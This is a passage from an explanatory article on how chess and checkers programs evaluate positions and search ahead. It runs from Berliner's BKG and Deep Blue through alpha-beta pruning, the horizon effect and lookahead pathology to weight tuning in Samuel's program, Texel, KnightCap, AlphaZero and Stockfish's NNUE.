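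Berliner rebuilt his backgammon program, BKG, along these lines. The old version had solved 45% of the textbook problems it could attempt, and the new one solved 66% of the full set. In the tests he reported, the new version took between 61% and 64% of the points against the old one. He considered even a 60% edge extreme in a dice game. In July 1979 a further version beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1 in an exhibition match. These results show that BKG had become much stronger, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from smoothness and how much from other changes. Berliner had also spent months adding knowledge to the program, which he said the new method made easier.

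Berliner suspected that other programs had the same fault without their programmers knowing. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a well-known checkers program at IBM, had tried combining features and was surprised to find that it didn't help. Samuel had grouped wide ranges of values into a few levels, with jumps between levels. Berliner conjectured that these jumps caused occasional serious errors that cancelled out the benefit of combining features.

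### Deep Blue

The best-known program with a hand-written evaluation is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It had 480 special chess chips, each with the evaluation function built into its circuits. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the function was probably more complicated than any that researchers had described before.

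The chip calculated the evaluation in two parts. The fast part covered terms that were easy to compute and likely to make a large difference, such as the average value of each piece on its square. The slow part scanned the board file by file for features including pins, trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety. The slow part was seldom necessary, because the fast part was often enough to show that a position was much too good or too bad to matter.

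The king safety term shows how detailed the evaluation was. If a king had not yet castled, the chip calculated how safe it would be after castling kingside, after castling queenside, and if it stayed in the centre. For each case it considered the attacking pieces, the pawns sheltering the king and the control of nearby squares. It then combined the three results, with weights that depended on how easy it was to castle and which destination was safest. Like one of Berliner's application coefficients, a separate table set how much king safety counted, based on the pieces left on the board.

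Hsu wrote that chess computers "optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize", and that this sometimes made them play in ways no person would. To correct this, his team had to add knowledge that chess books leave out because no human reader would need it.

The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who worked with the team, found a case where the advice in chess books was part of the problem. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalls a colleague fetching him to see how the machine handled an open file. Every beginner's book recommends putting a rook on the file, or both rooks if possible. But this usually leads to an exchange of rooks, after which there is little benefit in having occupied the file. Benjamin told the team that taking the file straight away was not necessarily best. Hsu was designing the new chip at the time, and he later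 thanked Benjamin for helping to improve its evaluation function.

The general rule about rooks was in print, and a programmer could easily have given it a weight. The exception came up only when Benjamin, a grandmaster, saw the program follow the rule in a position where he would have waited.

Human opponents were good at finding such gaps. In 1984 the international master David Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses, although Hsu considered the two about equal in strength. In the first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, Kasparov was level after four games and then won the last two. For the 1997 match Hsu wanted a machine that the team could correct quickly, so he made the weight of each positional feature adjustable from software. This also meant that he did not have to play chess well himself, because when designing the chip he only needed to know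 that a feature was important, and the team could decide later how important it was. The team changed the weights between games of the match.

### The end of the hand-written formula

Programmers went on extending such functions for years after Deep Blue. By 2015, Stockfish was the strongest program in the world, and Lai divided its evaluation into nine parts, some of which held many separate bonuses and penalties. One part covered threats to undefended pieces. Another moved the score towards zero when the remaining pieces were likely to produce a draw. Lai wrote that most programs had much simpler functions because adjusting that many numbers by hand was so difficult.

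Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in version 16.1, released in 2024. The program now evaluates positions with NNUE, a small, fast neural network trained on data. Version 16.1 also added a second network to quickly evaluate positions where one side is clearly ahead. In the developers' tests, the new version gained up to 27 Elo points over its predecessor, equivalent to an expected score of about 0.54 against it. The release included several other improvements, so this figure does not measure the effect of removing the old code, but Stockfish still became stronger without any hand-written rules about pawns, rooks and king safety.

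## Deciding how far to look ahead and where to stop

If White starts an exchange of queens in a level position, Shannon's formula gives 0 before and after the exchange, but +9 when White has taken Black's queen and Black has not yet recaptured. A program that stops searching at that point evaluates the position as an easy win for White.

Shannon considered adding terms for exchanges in progress to the evaluation formula, but decided it was better to let the program play them out. The search would handle short-term tactics such as forks (attacks on two pieces at once), leaving the evaluation to cover advantages likely to last longer than the lines the program could calculate, such as an opponent's weak pawn.

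A search can find good moves that the formula alone would reject. Giving up a queen lowers the score by nine points, but a program using Shannon's formula will do it if checkmate follows within the moves it searches, because the king is worth 200. Shannon expected such a machine to play "brilliantly" up to its limits. Beyond those limits it depends entirely on the formula, so the programmer has to choose carefully where the search stops.

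### Stopping in a quiet position

Shannon called a position *quiescent* when it was stable enough to evaluate. His test was a function g(P), which equals 1 for an unstable position and 0 for a stable one. A position is unstable if any of these conditions holds:

- a piece is under attack by a piece of lower value
- a piece has more attackers than defenders
- there is a check on a square that the opponent controls

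The program follows each line until g(P) is 0, but always for at least two moves by each side and never for more than about ten. Halfway through the exchange of queens, a less valuable black piece is attacking White's queen, so g(P) is 1 and the search goes on. After Black takes back, g(P) is 0 and the formula gives the correct score.

Shannon called this definition crude. It treats a position as unstable when a bishop attacks a rook, even if the rook can move away. It also treats a position as stable when a knight is about to jump to a square where it attacks both the king and queen.

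Modern programs use a *quiescence search* instead. When the main search reaches its depth limit, the program goes on looking at captures, and in some programs also at promotions and checks. Let f(P) be the evaluation from the point of view of the player to move, and let P_c be the position after a capture c. The score is then

Q(P) = max( f(P), max over c of −Q(P_c) )

The minus sign is there because a score that is good for one player is bad for the other. After White takes the queen, Black is to move and f(P) is −9. If Black takes back, the position is level with no more captures, and it scores 0. The larger of −9 and 0 is 0, so the program scores the exchange as level.

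The formula includes f(P) because players don't have to capture. Suppose material is level and Black's only capture is to take a defended pawn with the queen. Black wins a pawn and loses the queen, for a total of −8. Black can decline, so the position scores 0. Programmers call this option *standing pat*. They usually switch it off when the player is in check and search all the legal replies instead.

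Standing pat assumes that the player has some quiet move that is at least as good as doing nothing. This is usually true, but not when two of the player's pieces are under attack and only one can escape, or when a single piece is trapped.

### Skipping replies that cannot matter

Shannon estimated that searching three moves ahead for each side requires evaluating about a billion positions. At one microsecond each, this takes more than 16 minutes a move, or more than ten hours for one player's moves in a 40-move game. *Alpha-beta pruning* greatly reduces this work and still finds a move with the best minimax value.

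Alpha-beta pruning skips replies that can no longer affect the choice of move. In Shannon's small tree, White's moves A, B and C have three replies each and minimax scores of +1, −7 and −6. Suppose the program has evaluated all three replies to A, and the first reply to B that it examines scores −7. Black can now hold White to −7 or less after B, so the program skips the other two replies, which cannot make B better than A. If the first reply to C scores −6, the program skips the other two there as well, and has evaluated five positions instead of nine.

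In a deeper tree, the program tracks two numbers. *Alpha* is the score White is already sure of, and *beta* is the score Black can already hold White to. The program abandons a branch as soon as alpha equals or exceeds beta.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program always examines the best move first, a tree with b moves per position and an even depth of d plies requires only 2b^(d/2) − 1 evaluations. With 30 moves per position and six plies, that is 53,999 evaluations instead of 729 million. The program may save nothing if it always examines the best move last.

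Programs therefore try captures and other promising moves early. In *iterative deepening*, they also search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, using the best moves from each search to order the next. The shallow searches take little time compared with the final one.

### What "depth" means now

A ten-ply search with minimax or plain alpha-beta overlooks nothing within those ten plies, although its evaluation can still be wrong. Such a search needs a depth of nine plies to find a checkmate in five moves. According to an estimate in Stockfish's documentation, a full minimax search would reach a depth of only eight or perhaps ten plies, even at millions of positions per second.

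To search deeper, Stockfish takes risks. It *prunes* branches that look unpromising, skipping them until a later, deeper iteration. It applies *reductions* to other doubtful branches, searching them to a smaller depth to test whether they are bad. It also uses *extensions* to follow important branches, such as those that begin with a check, beyond the nominal depth.

Shannon had suggested something similar. He distinguished a type A search, which follows every line to a fixed depth, from a type B search, which follows only selected lines and stops only in quiet positions. A function h(P, M) would score whether move M was worth exploring in position P, with high values for checks, captures and attacks. The further the program went along a line, the higher a move would have to score to be examined. Shannon warned that this screening must not throw out moves that merely look bad. A move that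 leaves a piece where the opponent can take it is often very strong, because the opponent can't take the piece safely.

*Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, shows the scale of the pruning. It lists how many positions different versions searched from the starting position to reach a given depth.

| Depth | Stockfish 10 | Stockfish 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27,338 | 3,634 |
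| 20 | 4,186,926 | 631,058 |
| 30 | 134,803,005 | 6,276,969 |
| 40 | 10,014,646,570 | 41,399,955 |
| 49 | 120,597,835,455 | 356,737,000 |

A full tree with 30 moves per position would have about 590 trillion final positions at depth 10. Stockfish 17 searched 3,634 positions to reach that depth. At depth 50, the fiftieth root of the number of positions it searched was about 1.5, equivalent to about 1.5 moves per ply.

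Depth figures therefore can't be compared between versions. At depth 49, Stockfish 10 has searched 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17, although Stockfish 17 is the much stronger program.

The same depth can mean different things even within one program. Users can ask Stockfish for its best several moves instead of only one. When the developers fixed the depth at 18, the program played 46 Elo points better when finding two moves instead of one, and 64 points better when finding five, presumably because it discarded fewer good moves too early. With a fixed amount of time, finding five moves instead of one made it 235 points weaker, because the extra work left less time for the best move.

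Heavy pruning sometimes makes Stockfish miss a short checkmate until it reaches a high depth, and players notice. A plain minimax search would have found the checkmate much sooner. The developers try to reduce the problem without slowing the program down. *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026), a page on Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, describes one such change by Guy Vreuls to *futility pruning*. This technique abandons a branch when its evaluation is already so far beyond the current bound that further search seems pointless.

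Vreuls made the depth limit for this pruning depend on the scores. The limit is 19 plies when the evaluation and the bound are near zero and falls to 13 when they are very large, so the program prunes less in one-sided positions, where forced mates are more common. In 203,424 fast games, the changed version won 52,600 and lost 52,529, so pruning less did not visibly weaken it.

### The horizon effect

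A search that stops at a fixed depth can suffer from the *horizon effect*, which Berliner named in 1973.

Suppose a program is playing White and searches two plies, followed by a quiescence search. Material is level, but White's bishop is trapped and Black will win it whatever White does. White can push a pawn to attack the black queen, and Black's best answer is to take the pawn.

| White's choice | What happens within two plies | Score the program gets | Eventual result |
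|---|---|---|---|
| Make a useful move elsewhere | Black takes the bishop | −3 | −3 |
| Push the pawn | Black takes the pawn | −1 | −4 |

The program pushes the pawn because −1 is better than −3. But the bishop is still trapped, so White then loses it too and ends up four points behind instead of three. The quiescence search doesn't help, because after Black takes the pawn it is White's turn and White has no useful capture, so the program stands pat at −1. That score would be right only if White had a quiet move that saved the bishop, and there isn't one.

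Searching four plies would solve this case, since the search would reach both losses in the second line and the program would compare −4 with −3. But if White can offer a second pawn in the same way, the four-ply program gives up both pawns. It scores this line −2 and finishes at −5. A deeper search moves the horizon further away, but some delaying sequences are always long enough to reach past it.

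Berliner also described the reverse case, in which a program takes a small gain now because the larger gain from waiting lies beyond its horizon. Both errors occur because the program compares lines that end at different stages of the same events. Extensions help because they search forcing moves more deeply than other moves, and delaying moves tend to be forcing. But a program cannot extend every line, so the problem remains.

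### What extra depth buys

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, measured how much searching deeper helped Belle, a chess machine he had built with Joe Condon, by having versions that searched to different depths play each other. The usually quoted result is a gain of about 200 rating points for each extra ply. With well-ordered alpha-beta and 30 moves per position, searching one ply deeper takes about 5.5 times as long, so doing it in the same time requires roughly two and a half doublings of speed. Each doubling is therefore worth about 80 points.

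This figure probably overstates the gain against other opponents. The rating list of SSDF, a Swedish group that plays different programs against each other, suggested a gain of only 35 points per doubling of speed. In a forum debate about that list, *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, Nerici (2003) pointed out that the method of measurement matters and said he thought Thompson's experiments had used self-play. Two copies of one program share the same evaluation and blind spots, so the deeper copy can often see everything the shallower one sees and a little more.

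Extra thinking time helps a program less when it already has plenty, as tests by Stockfish's developers show. In games with 60 seconds per player and 0.6 seconds added per move, a version of Stockfish with eight times as long to think won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5 against an otherwise identical opponent. That is a gain of 218 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling of time. With only 10 seconds per player and 0.1 seconds added per move, two matches together suggest a gain of about 393 points for eight times the time, or 131 per doubling.

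A contributor to *Elo Increase per Doubling*, a thread on TalkChess, suggested that searching deeper brings smaller gains because each extra ply is less likely to turn up a better move than the one already found. Draws also reduce the measured Elo gains. According to Stockfish's documentation, the strongest programs now draw nearly all their games against each other from balanced openings, so a program can find better moves without winning many more games.

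Improving the program can help more than giving it a great deal of extra time. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in the fast games, and about sixteen times as long in the 60-second games. Stockfish 17 has a better evaluation and a better search, so the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

Even exact values help less than they once did. Access to all the six-piece endgame tablebases added 16.5 Elo points to Stockfish 9, but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. The newer program usually plays these endings well enough without looking up the answer, or reaches them when the result is already settled.

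### When looking further makes things worse

Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found that in simple mathematical models of a game, each additional ply of minimax search makes the score less reliable. Programmers had assumed that a deeper search makes it more reliable. Nau called the effect *pathology*, and it is now known as lookahead pathology.

A small model shows how it happens. Every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If each position independently has a 38.2% chance of being lost, the proportion of lost positions stays the same at every level of the tree, because 0.618² = 0.382. The evaluation function is wrong about 10% of positions, also independently.

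Now suppose the program looks one ply ahead from a lost position. Both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the evaluation gets either position wrong, the program rates a losing move as winning. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

The program does better in won positions. If only one move wins, the program misses the win when it misjudges that move and judges the other correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. If both moves win, it has to misjudge both, which has a probability of 1%. The average over won positions is 7.1%. Over all positions, the error rate rises from 10% to 11.7%, and it keeps rising as the search gets deeper.

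| Plies searched | Share of positions the program gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

Minimax has this effect because it picks the highest or lowest of several uncertain estimates, and the most extreme estimate is often that extreme because of an error.

The results from Belle and Stockfish show that chess doesn't behave like this overall. The most important difference is that neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other, whereas in the model their results are independent. If White is a queen ahead in chess, for example, White will still be winning after most pairs of moves.

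The opposite extreme is a position so one-sided that no move by either player changes the result. With the same two moves per position and 10% rate of independent errors, a two-ply search gets the result wrong only 2.0% of the time if the player to move is losing, and 3.6% if that player is winning. Minimax reduces errors here because a correct evaluation of a neighbouring position usually overrides a single wrong one. Real positions lie between the two extremes. Beal and Nau each later showed that this kind of similarity between neighbouring positions can make the pathology disappear.

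Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studied the same problem, pointed to another difference. Some lines in chess end early, in checkmate for example, and the program then gets an exact result instead of an estimate. The deeper it searches, the more of these results it finds. Many bad moves lose material within a few plies, so a short search eliminates them with little risk of error. Chess programs also reduce errors by choosing quiet positions to evaluate, where their estimates are more accurate.

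A deeper search may still not help in a particular position. In the model, the benefit depends on the game and on how the evaluation's errors are distributed across its positions. If the evaluation makes the same mistake in every position the program can reach, minimax cannot correct it.

### Fortresses

A *fortress* is a position in which the weaker side has much less material but can stop the opponent from making progress. A well-known example has a white king, a dark-squared bishop and a pawn on the a-file against a lone black king on a8. The pawn has to promote on a8, a light square, so the bishop can never attack it. Black moves the king back and forth between the corner and the squares beside it. If White takes those squares away, Black has no legal move and the game is a draw by stalemate.

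Shannon's formula gives White +4 for the extra bishop and pawn, and a little more for mobility. Searching deeper barely changes this score. As long as White avoids stalemate and keeps the pawn, White is still a bishop and pawn ahead wherever the search stops, so nearly every line scores about +4. The search takes maximums and minimums of these scores, so its result is also about +4.

A deep enough search would find that the fortress is a draw under the fifty-move rule, but with the counter at zero that draw is 100 plies away. This error differs from the horizon effect, in which the search stops just before something important happens. In a fortress there is no such event to find, and the program cannot tell a lack of progress from a safe advantage.

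Tablebases solve this small example but don't cover fortresses with more pieces, such as a position where pawns block each other across the whole board and White has an extra rook with no open file. The rook may have plenty of legal moves behind its own pawns, so a mobility term can make the evaluation less accurate. A person sees that no white piece can get through and stops calculating. To reach the same conclusion, the program needs a rule about which barriers will hold, or enough examples to learn one.

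In January 2026 Stockfish's developers announced that Stockfish 18 could detect stalemates and evaluate fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". They attributed this to several refinements of the search, including one called *correction history*. When a search gives a different score from the evaluation function, the program records the difference and uses it to adjust its evaluation of positions with similar patterns. For example, if searches repeatedly give positions with a certain pawn formation lower scores than the evaluation function does, the program lowers its evaluation of other positions with that formation.

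This could help with some fortresses, because information from lines that end in a draw can spread to lines that don't. It should help least when no line within reach ends in a draw, since the search result then matches the mistaken evaluation. The developers published no figures for fortresses. The overall gain of up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17 doesn't show how much the change helps with them, because fortresses decide few games and the release also had a new network. A direct test would be to count how many known fortresses the program scores close to zero.

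### Accuracy or speed

A more accurate evaluation function usually takes longer to calculate, so the program examines fewer positions in the time available and cannot search as deeply. Because a deeper search can correct errors in the evaluation, the most accurate function is not necessarily the best one for a program.

Stockfish faced this choice in 2020, when it replaced its hand-written evaluation with NNUE, a neural network, in most positions. The network roughly halved the search speed, but according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the project, the program still gained at least 80 Elo points. A later experiment shows how much lost speed alone can weaken the program. The network saves time by updating its previous calculation after each move instead of starting again. When the developers switched this off, the program gave the same evaluations 46% more slowly and lost about 68 Elo points.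 The network had to make up for a loss of roughly this kind before it could improve the program.

Most choices are closer than that. For small changes, the developers found that each 1% of extra speed adds about 2.1 Elo points in 10-second games and 1.4 points in 60-second games. Suppose a new network is 5% slower, but its greater accuracy adds 9 points. The program gets slightly worse in 10-second games, where it loses about 10.5 points from the lower speed, but improves in 60-second games, where it loses only about 7.

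A change to the network in February 2026 followed this pattern. The developers doubled the size of the network's second layer from 16 to 32 units, which requires more arithmetic for each position. Stockfish (2026) reported the results in the release notes for a development version. In 189,184 fast games, the new network won 49,649 and lost 49,635, which is no gain. In 37,902 slower games, it won 9,833 and lost 9,509, a gain of about 3 Elo points, and the developers adopted it.

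Next Chess Move's *Update NNUE architecture to SFNNv7 with larger L1 size of 2048* describes an earlier enlargement of the network that improved accuracy more but also slowed the program more. With both versions limited to 25,000 positions a move, the new network was about 21 Elo points stronger. It was also 7% slower, and it lost the test in fast games by 3,299 to 3,058. It passed only when each player had three minutes plus 1.8 seconds per move. Evidently, not all of the 21-point gain carried over to normal games, where the program searches many more positions and can correct more of the old network's errors.

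Developers can separate accuracy from speed by limiting each player to a set number of positions instead of seconds. They did this in August 2026 with a network trained by a new method. The new network was slower because its intermediate results had fewer zeros than the old network's, and the program can skip the arithmetic for zeros. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) gives the results, from which the Elo differences can be calculated.

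| Conditions | Games | New network won | Lost | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast games | 376,800 | 97,403 | 98,082 | −0.6 |
| Fast games with a budget of positions | 22,812 | 6,130 | 5,891 | +3.6 |
| Long games | 139,242 | 36,650 | 36,248 | +1.0 |
| Longest games | 71,720 | 18,989 | 18,641 | +1.7 |

The new network judges positions better, but in fast games its lower speed more than cancels the benefit. The developers accepted it because of its results in long games and because it takes less time and memory to train.

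In May 2026 the developers tested a version without the small second network that Stockfish 16.1 had added for speed. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) records that this version was 2.5% slower on the programmer's computer, and that it won 8,492 and lost 8,795 of 33,696 fast games. But the small network's design had fallen behind the main one's, and keeping it meant training and maintaining two networks. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, has only the main network, and the developers say the program now plays better in positions the small one had handled badly.

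## Fitting the evaluation to the results of games

Chess experts were a poor source of weights. Klein recounts in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) that Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its positional moves, so that he could correct the program. The player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

Game results are easier to collect, and the rules define them unambiguously. A programmer can list the features and have a computer find the weights that best predict who wins. Some programmers fitted their weights to masters' moves instead. Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* mentions Thomas Nitsche, who in 1982 looked for weights that brought his program's choices close to a grandmaster's. At best, such a program learns to choose the moves the grandmaster would, including the mistakes.

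### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was adjusting its own weights by the late 1950s. As Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, its evaluation was a weighted sum like Shannon's. He fixed the weight of one term, the advantage in pieces. He also supplied a list of 38 other terms, of which the program used 16 at a time, and he left it to find their weights and even their signs. It worked like this:

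1. Score the current position with the formula and save the score.
2. After the program's move and the opponent's reply, search several plies ahead from the new position and take the minimax score.
3. Subtract the saved score from the new one. Samuel called the difference delta.
4. If delta is positive, the saved score was too low, so the terms that favoured the program deserved more weight and the terms against it less. If delta is negative, the reverse holds.

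The program adjusted the weights indirectly. It recorded how often each term's sign agreed with the sign of delta, and gave the largest weights to the terms with the strongest correlation. It returned terms that repeatedly ranked last to the reserve list and replaced them with others.

The method relies on a search scoring a position more accurately than the formula alone. Samuel wanted the formula's score for a position to match its score for the position at the end of the most likely line of play. A formula that did this perfectly would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game.

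But none of these four steps depends on who won. Samuel admitted in a footnote that his argument contained a logical fallacy, because the program might settle on terms that have nothing to do with good play. For example, it might count the squares on the board. That count never changes, so delta would always be zero and the program would make no corrections, even though the count is useless for choosing a move.

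The piece-advantage term, whose weight was fixed, prevented this. Its value changes whenever a player captures a piece, so the total score cannot stay constant. Its sign also determines whether the program learns to win or to lose. Samuel wrote that with the sign reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers. He therefore regarded this term as one of the instructions that define the task. However, piece advantage is only a stand-in for the real goal, which is to leave the opponent without a move.

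The program also used the results of games to decide when to copy or reset weights. It played both sides, as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game was cut off, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha did badly several times (usually three), the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a poor set of values.

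In its first 28 games, the program went from extremely poor play to roughly the level of a better-than-average player, but its learning was erratic. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. This was partly because the opponent's blunders raised delta, and the program then gave credit to whichever terms happened to be positive. To fix this, Samuel made the weights respond less to positive deltas. Play became more stable, but in the follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

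### One step of Texel tuning

A more direct method is to compare each score with the result of the game. Peter Österlund did this for his chess program Texel, and other programmers now call the method Texel tuning. He described it in January 2014 in Tom Likens's forum thread *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*. Miguel Ballicora had proposed a similar method in 2009 for his program Gaviota.

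According to Österlund, in *Texel's Tuning Method*, the data came from 64,000 very fast games that versions of Texel had already played in earlier tests. These contained about 8.8 million usable positions, each with the result of its game: 1 if White won, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if Black won. For each position, a quiescence search gives a score s in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and a formula turns it into a predicted result:

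```
prediction = 1 / (1 + 10^(−K·s/400))
error      = average of (result − prediction)²
```

K adjusts the scale to suit the program. With K = 1, the first line is Elo's formula with a score in place of a rating lead, so a score of +100 centipawns predicts a result of 0.64. The best value of K for Texel was 1.13, which raises that prediction to 0.66. Österlund calculated K once and then kept it fixed.

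In this example, K = 1 and White's only advantage in each of four positions is an extra pawn, which is doubled. The evaluation gives each position +100. White won one of the games, drew two and lost one. The table shows the squared errors before and after raising the penalty for a doubled pawn by 50 centipawns.

| Result of the game | Error at +100 | Error at +50 |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.130 | 0.184 |
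| Draw | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Draw | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Loss | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| Average | 0.145 | 0.130 |

With the new penalty, the prediction is worse for the win and better for the other three results, so the average error falls. It would fall a little further, to 0.125, if the penalty cancelled the extra pawn completely, because White's average result was a half. But the same penalty applies wherever there is a doubled pawn, so its final value is a compromise among all the positions in the data.

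A simple search for better weights raises one weight by one unit, recalculates the average error, and keeps the change if the error has fallen. Otherwise it tries lowering the weight. It goes through all the weights repeatedly until no single change reduces the error. Texel had about 400 weights, and a 16-core computer usually finished the search in under six hours.

The method also handles features that overlap. In the same thread, the programmer Ed Schröder recalled that his program tended to push the pawn in front of its rook two squares, because this gave the rook two more squares to move to and so raised the mobility score. He corrected this by hand, giving the pawn a higher value on the squares further back. Texel tuning adjusts both weights together, which corrects for the double counting.

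Österlund measured a total gain of 99.6 Elo points from tuning. The largest part, 39.4 points, came from putting back positions he had left out of the data because he assumed they only added noise. In these positions, the quiescence score differed greatly from the score of the full search. Including them presumably helped because the program has to evaluate such positions in real games too.

### What the results cannot teach

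Some of Texel's new weights looked strange. A white queen on b7 in the middlegame lowered White's score by 128 centipawns, and a white king on b8, on Black's back rank, raised it by 200. Österlund had not investigated the causes, but his theory was that a queen usually arrives on b7 early in the game by taking a pawn there, and the opponent is then about to win a pawn back. If so, the penalty improves the average prediction but produces a large error whenever the queen is on b7 for another reason.

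His main worry was that a feature might accompany winning without causing it. Tuning might give such a feature a high weight, and the program would then play for it without winning any more often. Slater's mobility figures had the same weakness. Tuning can't show whether a feature causes wins, because it uses only games that the program has already played. Österlund relied on the new version's results in fresh games, which show whether the weights help overall but not which of them are misleading.

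The results also depend on the players' skill. A bishop and knight can force checkmate against a lone king, but the technique is difficult. If Texel didn't know it, all its games with this ending would be draws, and tuning would make it score a won ending as level. Tuning can add other knowledge by building on what the program already has. A program that values mobility will tend to win with two bishops even if it has no bonus for them. Tuning then finds the bonus, and a second round of games may show that the bonus should be higher.

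### KnightCap

Texel tuning gives every position in a game the same label, so a position White was winning counts as a loss if White blundered 30 moves later. Samuel's method has the opposite fault, because it compares a score only with the score a short time later. KnightCap, a chess program from the late 1990s, used a mixture of the two.

As Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver explain in *KnightCap*, the program searches from each position in a game and notes the evaluation at the end of the best line. Let J_t be that evaluation at step t, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let d_t = J_(t+1) − J_t be the change at the next step. At the last step, the actual result of the game replaces the score. After the game, the program changes its weights w by

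```
w ← w + α · Σ_t [ ∇J_t · (d_t + λ·d_(t+1) + λ²·d_(t+2) + ...) ]
```

Here ∇J_t measures how strongly each weight affected the score at step t, and α sets the size of the adjustment to the weights. If λ is 0, each score moves towards the next one, as in Samuel's program. If λ is 1, the changes in score add up to the difference between the current score and the final result, as in Texel tuning. KnightCap used 0.7, so a change in score three steps later counted for about a third as much as an immediate one. Because the sequence of scores ends with the game's actual result, a formula that gave every position the same number would make errors at the end of each decisive game.

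The programmers started KnightCap with values for the pieces and set every other weight to zero. It then played on the Free Internet Chess Server against people and other programs. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games over three days. (A companion paper, *TDLeaf(lambda)*, gives the final rating as 2100, and the ratings had a margin of error of about 50 points.) In a later comparison, the learned weights were perhaps 50 to 100 rating points better than a set the programmers had written by hand.

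KnightCap had the same problem with opponents' blunders as Samuel's program. It ignored any rise in the score unless it had predicted the opponent's move, because otherwise it would have learned to expect opponents to make mistakes.

Two further experiments showed that the fast improvement depended on the starting weights and the opponents. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, even the queen's, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than a thousand games. After learning from 600 games against itself, KnightCap scored 11% against the version that had learned online. Chess has no dice, so the program kept playing similar games against itself and rarely reached the positions that strong opponents would have forced on it.

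### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in full in 2018, succeeded with self-play and without any starting values for the pieces. Its evaluation is a large neural network, a formula with millions of weights arranged in layers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe its two outputs for a position s:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

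The symbol θ stands for all the weights, which start as random numbers. The number v is the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and p gives the probability of choosing each legal move.

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search. It extends its tree one line at a time, following moves that have a high probability or have scored well so far. It evaluates the new position at the end of the line and includes that value in the average for each move along the way. During training it does this 800 times before each move. Good moves get most of the visits, and the share of visits that each move receives forms a second set of probabilities, π, which corrects the network's first guess, p.

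When a game ends, its result z (+1, 0 or −1) becomes the label for positions in it. The training adjusts θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c·‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result, v, and the real one. If v was 0.2 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second term, summed over the moves, is smallest when p equals π. If the search divides its visits 70 to 30 between two moves to which the network gave 50% each, the term is 0.69. It would fall to 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched the search. The third term is a small penalty that discourages very large weights.

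AlphaZero's training avoided KnightCap's repetitive games by choosing the first 30 plies partly at random and adding noise to p. It also used far more games than KnightCap's. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports 44 million for the AlphaZero networks it tested.

Some of the labels came from unfinished games. In the version that McGrath and colleagues trained, a side resigned in 80% of the games once its expected score fell to 5% or less, so the network's own evaluation decided the result. The other 20% continued to the end, so their results could correct the network if it wrongly evaluated some kind of position as lost.

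AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero was still stronger than the version of Stockfish it played. The same design also worked for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and for Go. People had spent decades listing features of Go positions, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that nobody had managed to write a successful evaluation for the game by hand.

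### Where NNUE gets its labels

AlphaZero's network is too slow for Stockfish, which uses the much smaller NNUE. In NNUE's first version, each input represented one combination of the king's square, another piece and that piece's square. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so Stockfish can update the network's calculations quickly after each move.

The first NNUE networks learned from the hand-written formula's evaluations rather than from game results. According to Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, the training used evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to a moderate depth. The network learned to predict in one step the value that the formula would give after a search, which is close to what Samuel had wanted from his own formula.

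Stockfish now gets its labels from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Training for version 18 could use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. In September 2026, the Stockfish project reported that training for version 19 used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, although it also included other changes.

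People still choose some of the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs for threatened pieces, and version 19 removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. These are features in the old sense, except that nobody has to assign a value to a threat or a pair of pawns.

### What ties the labels to real games

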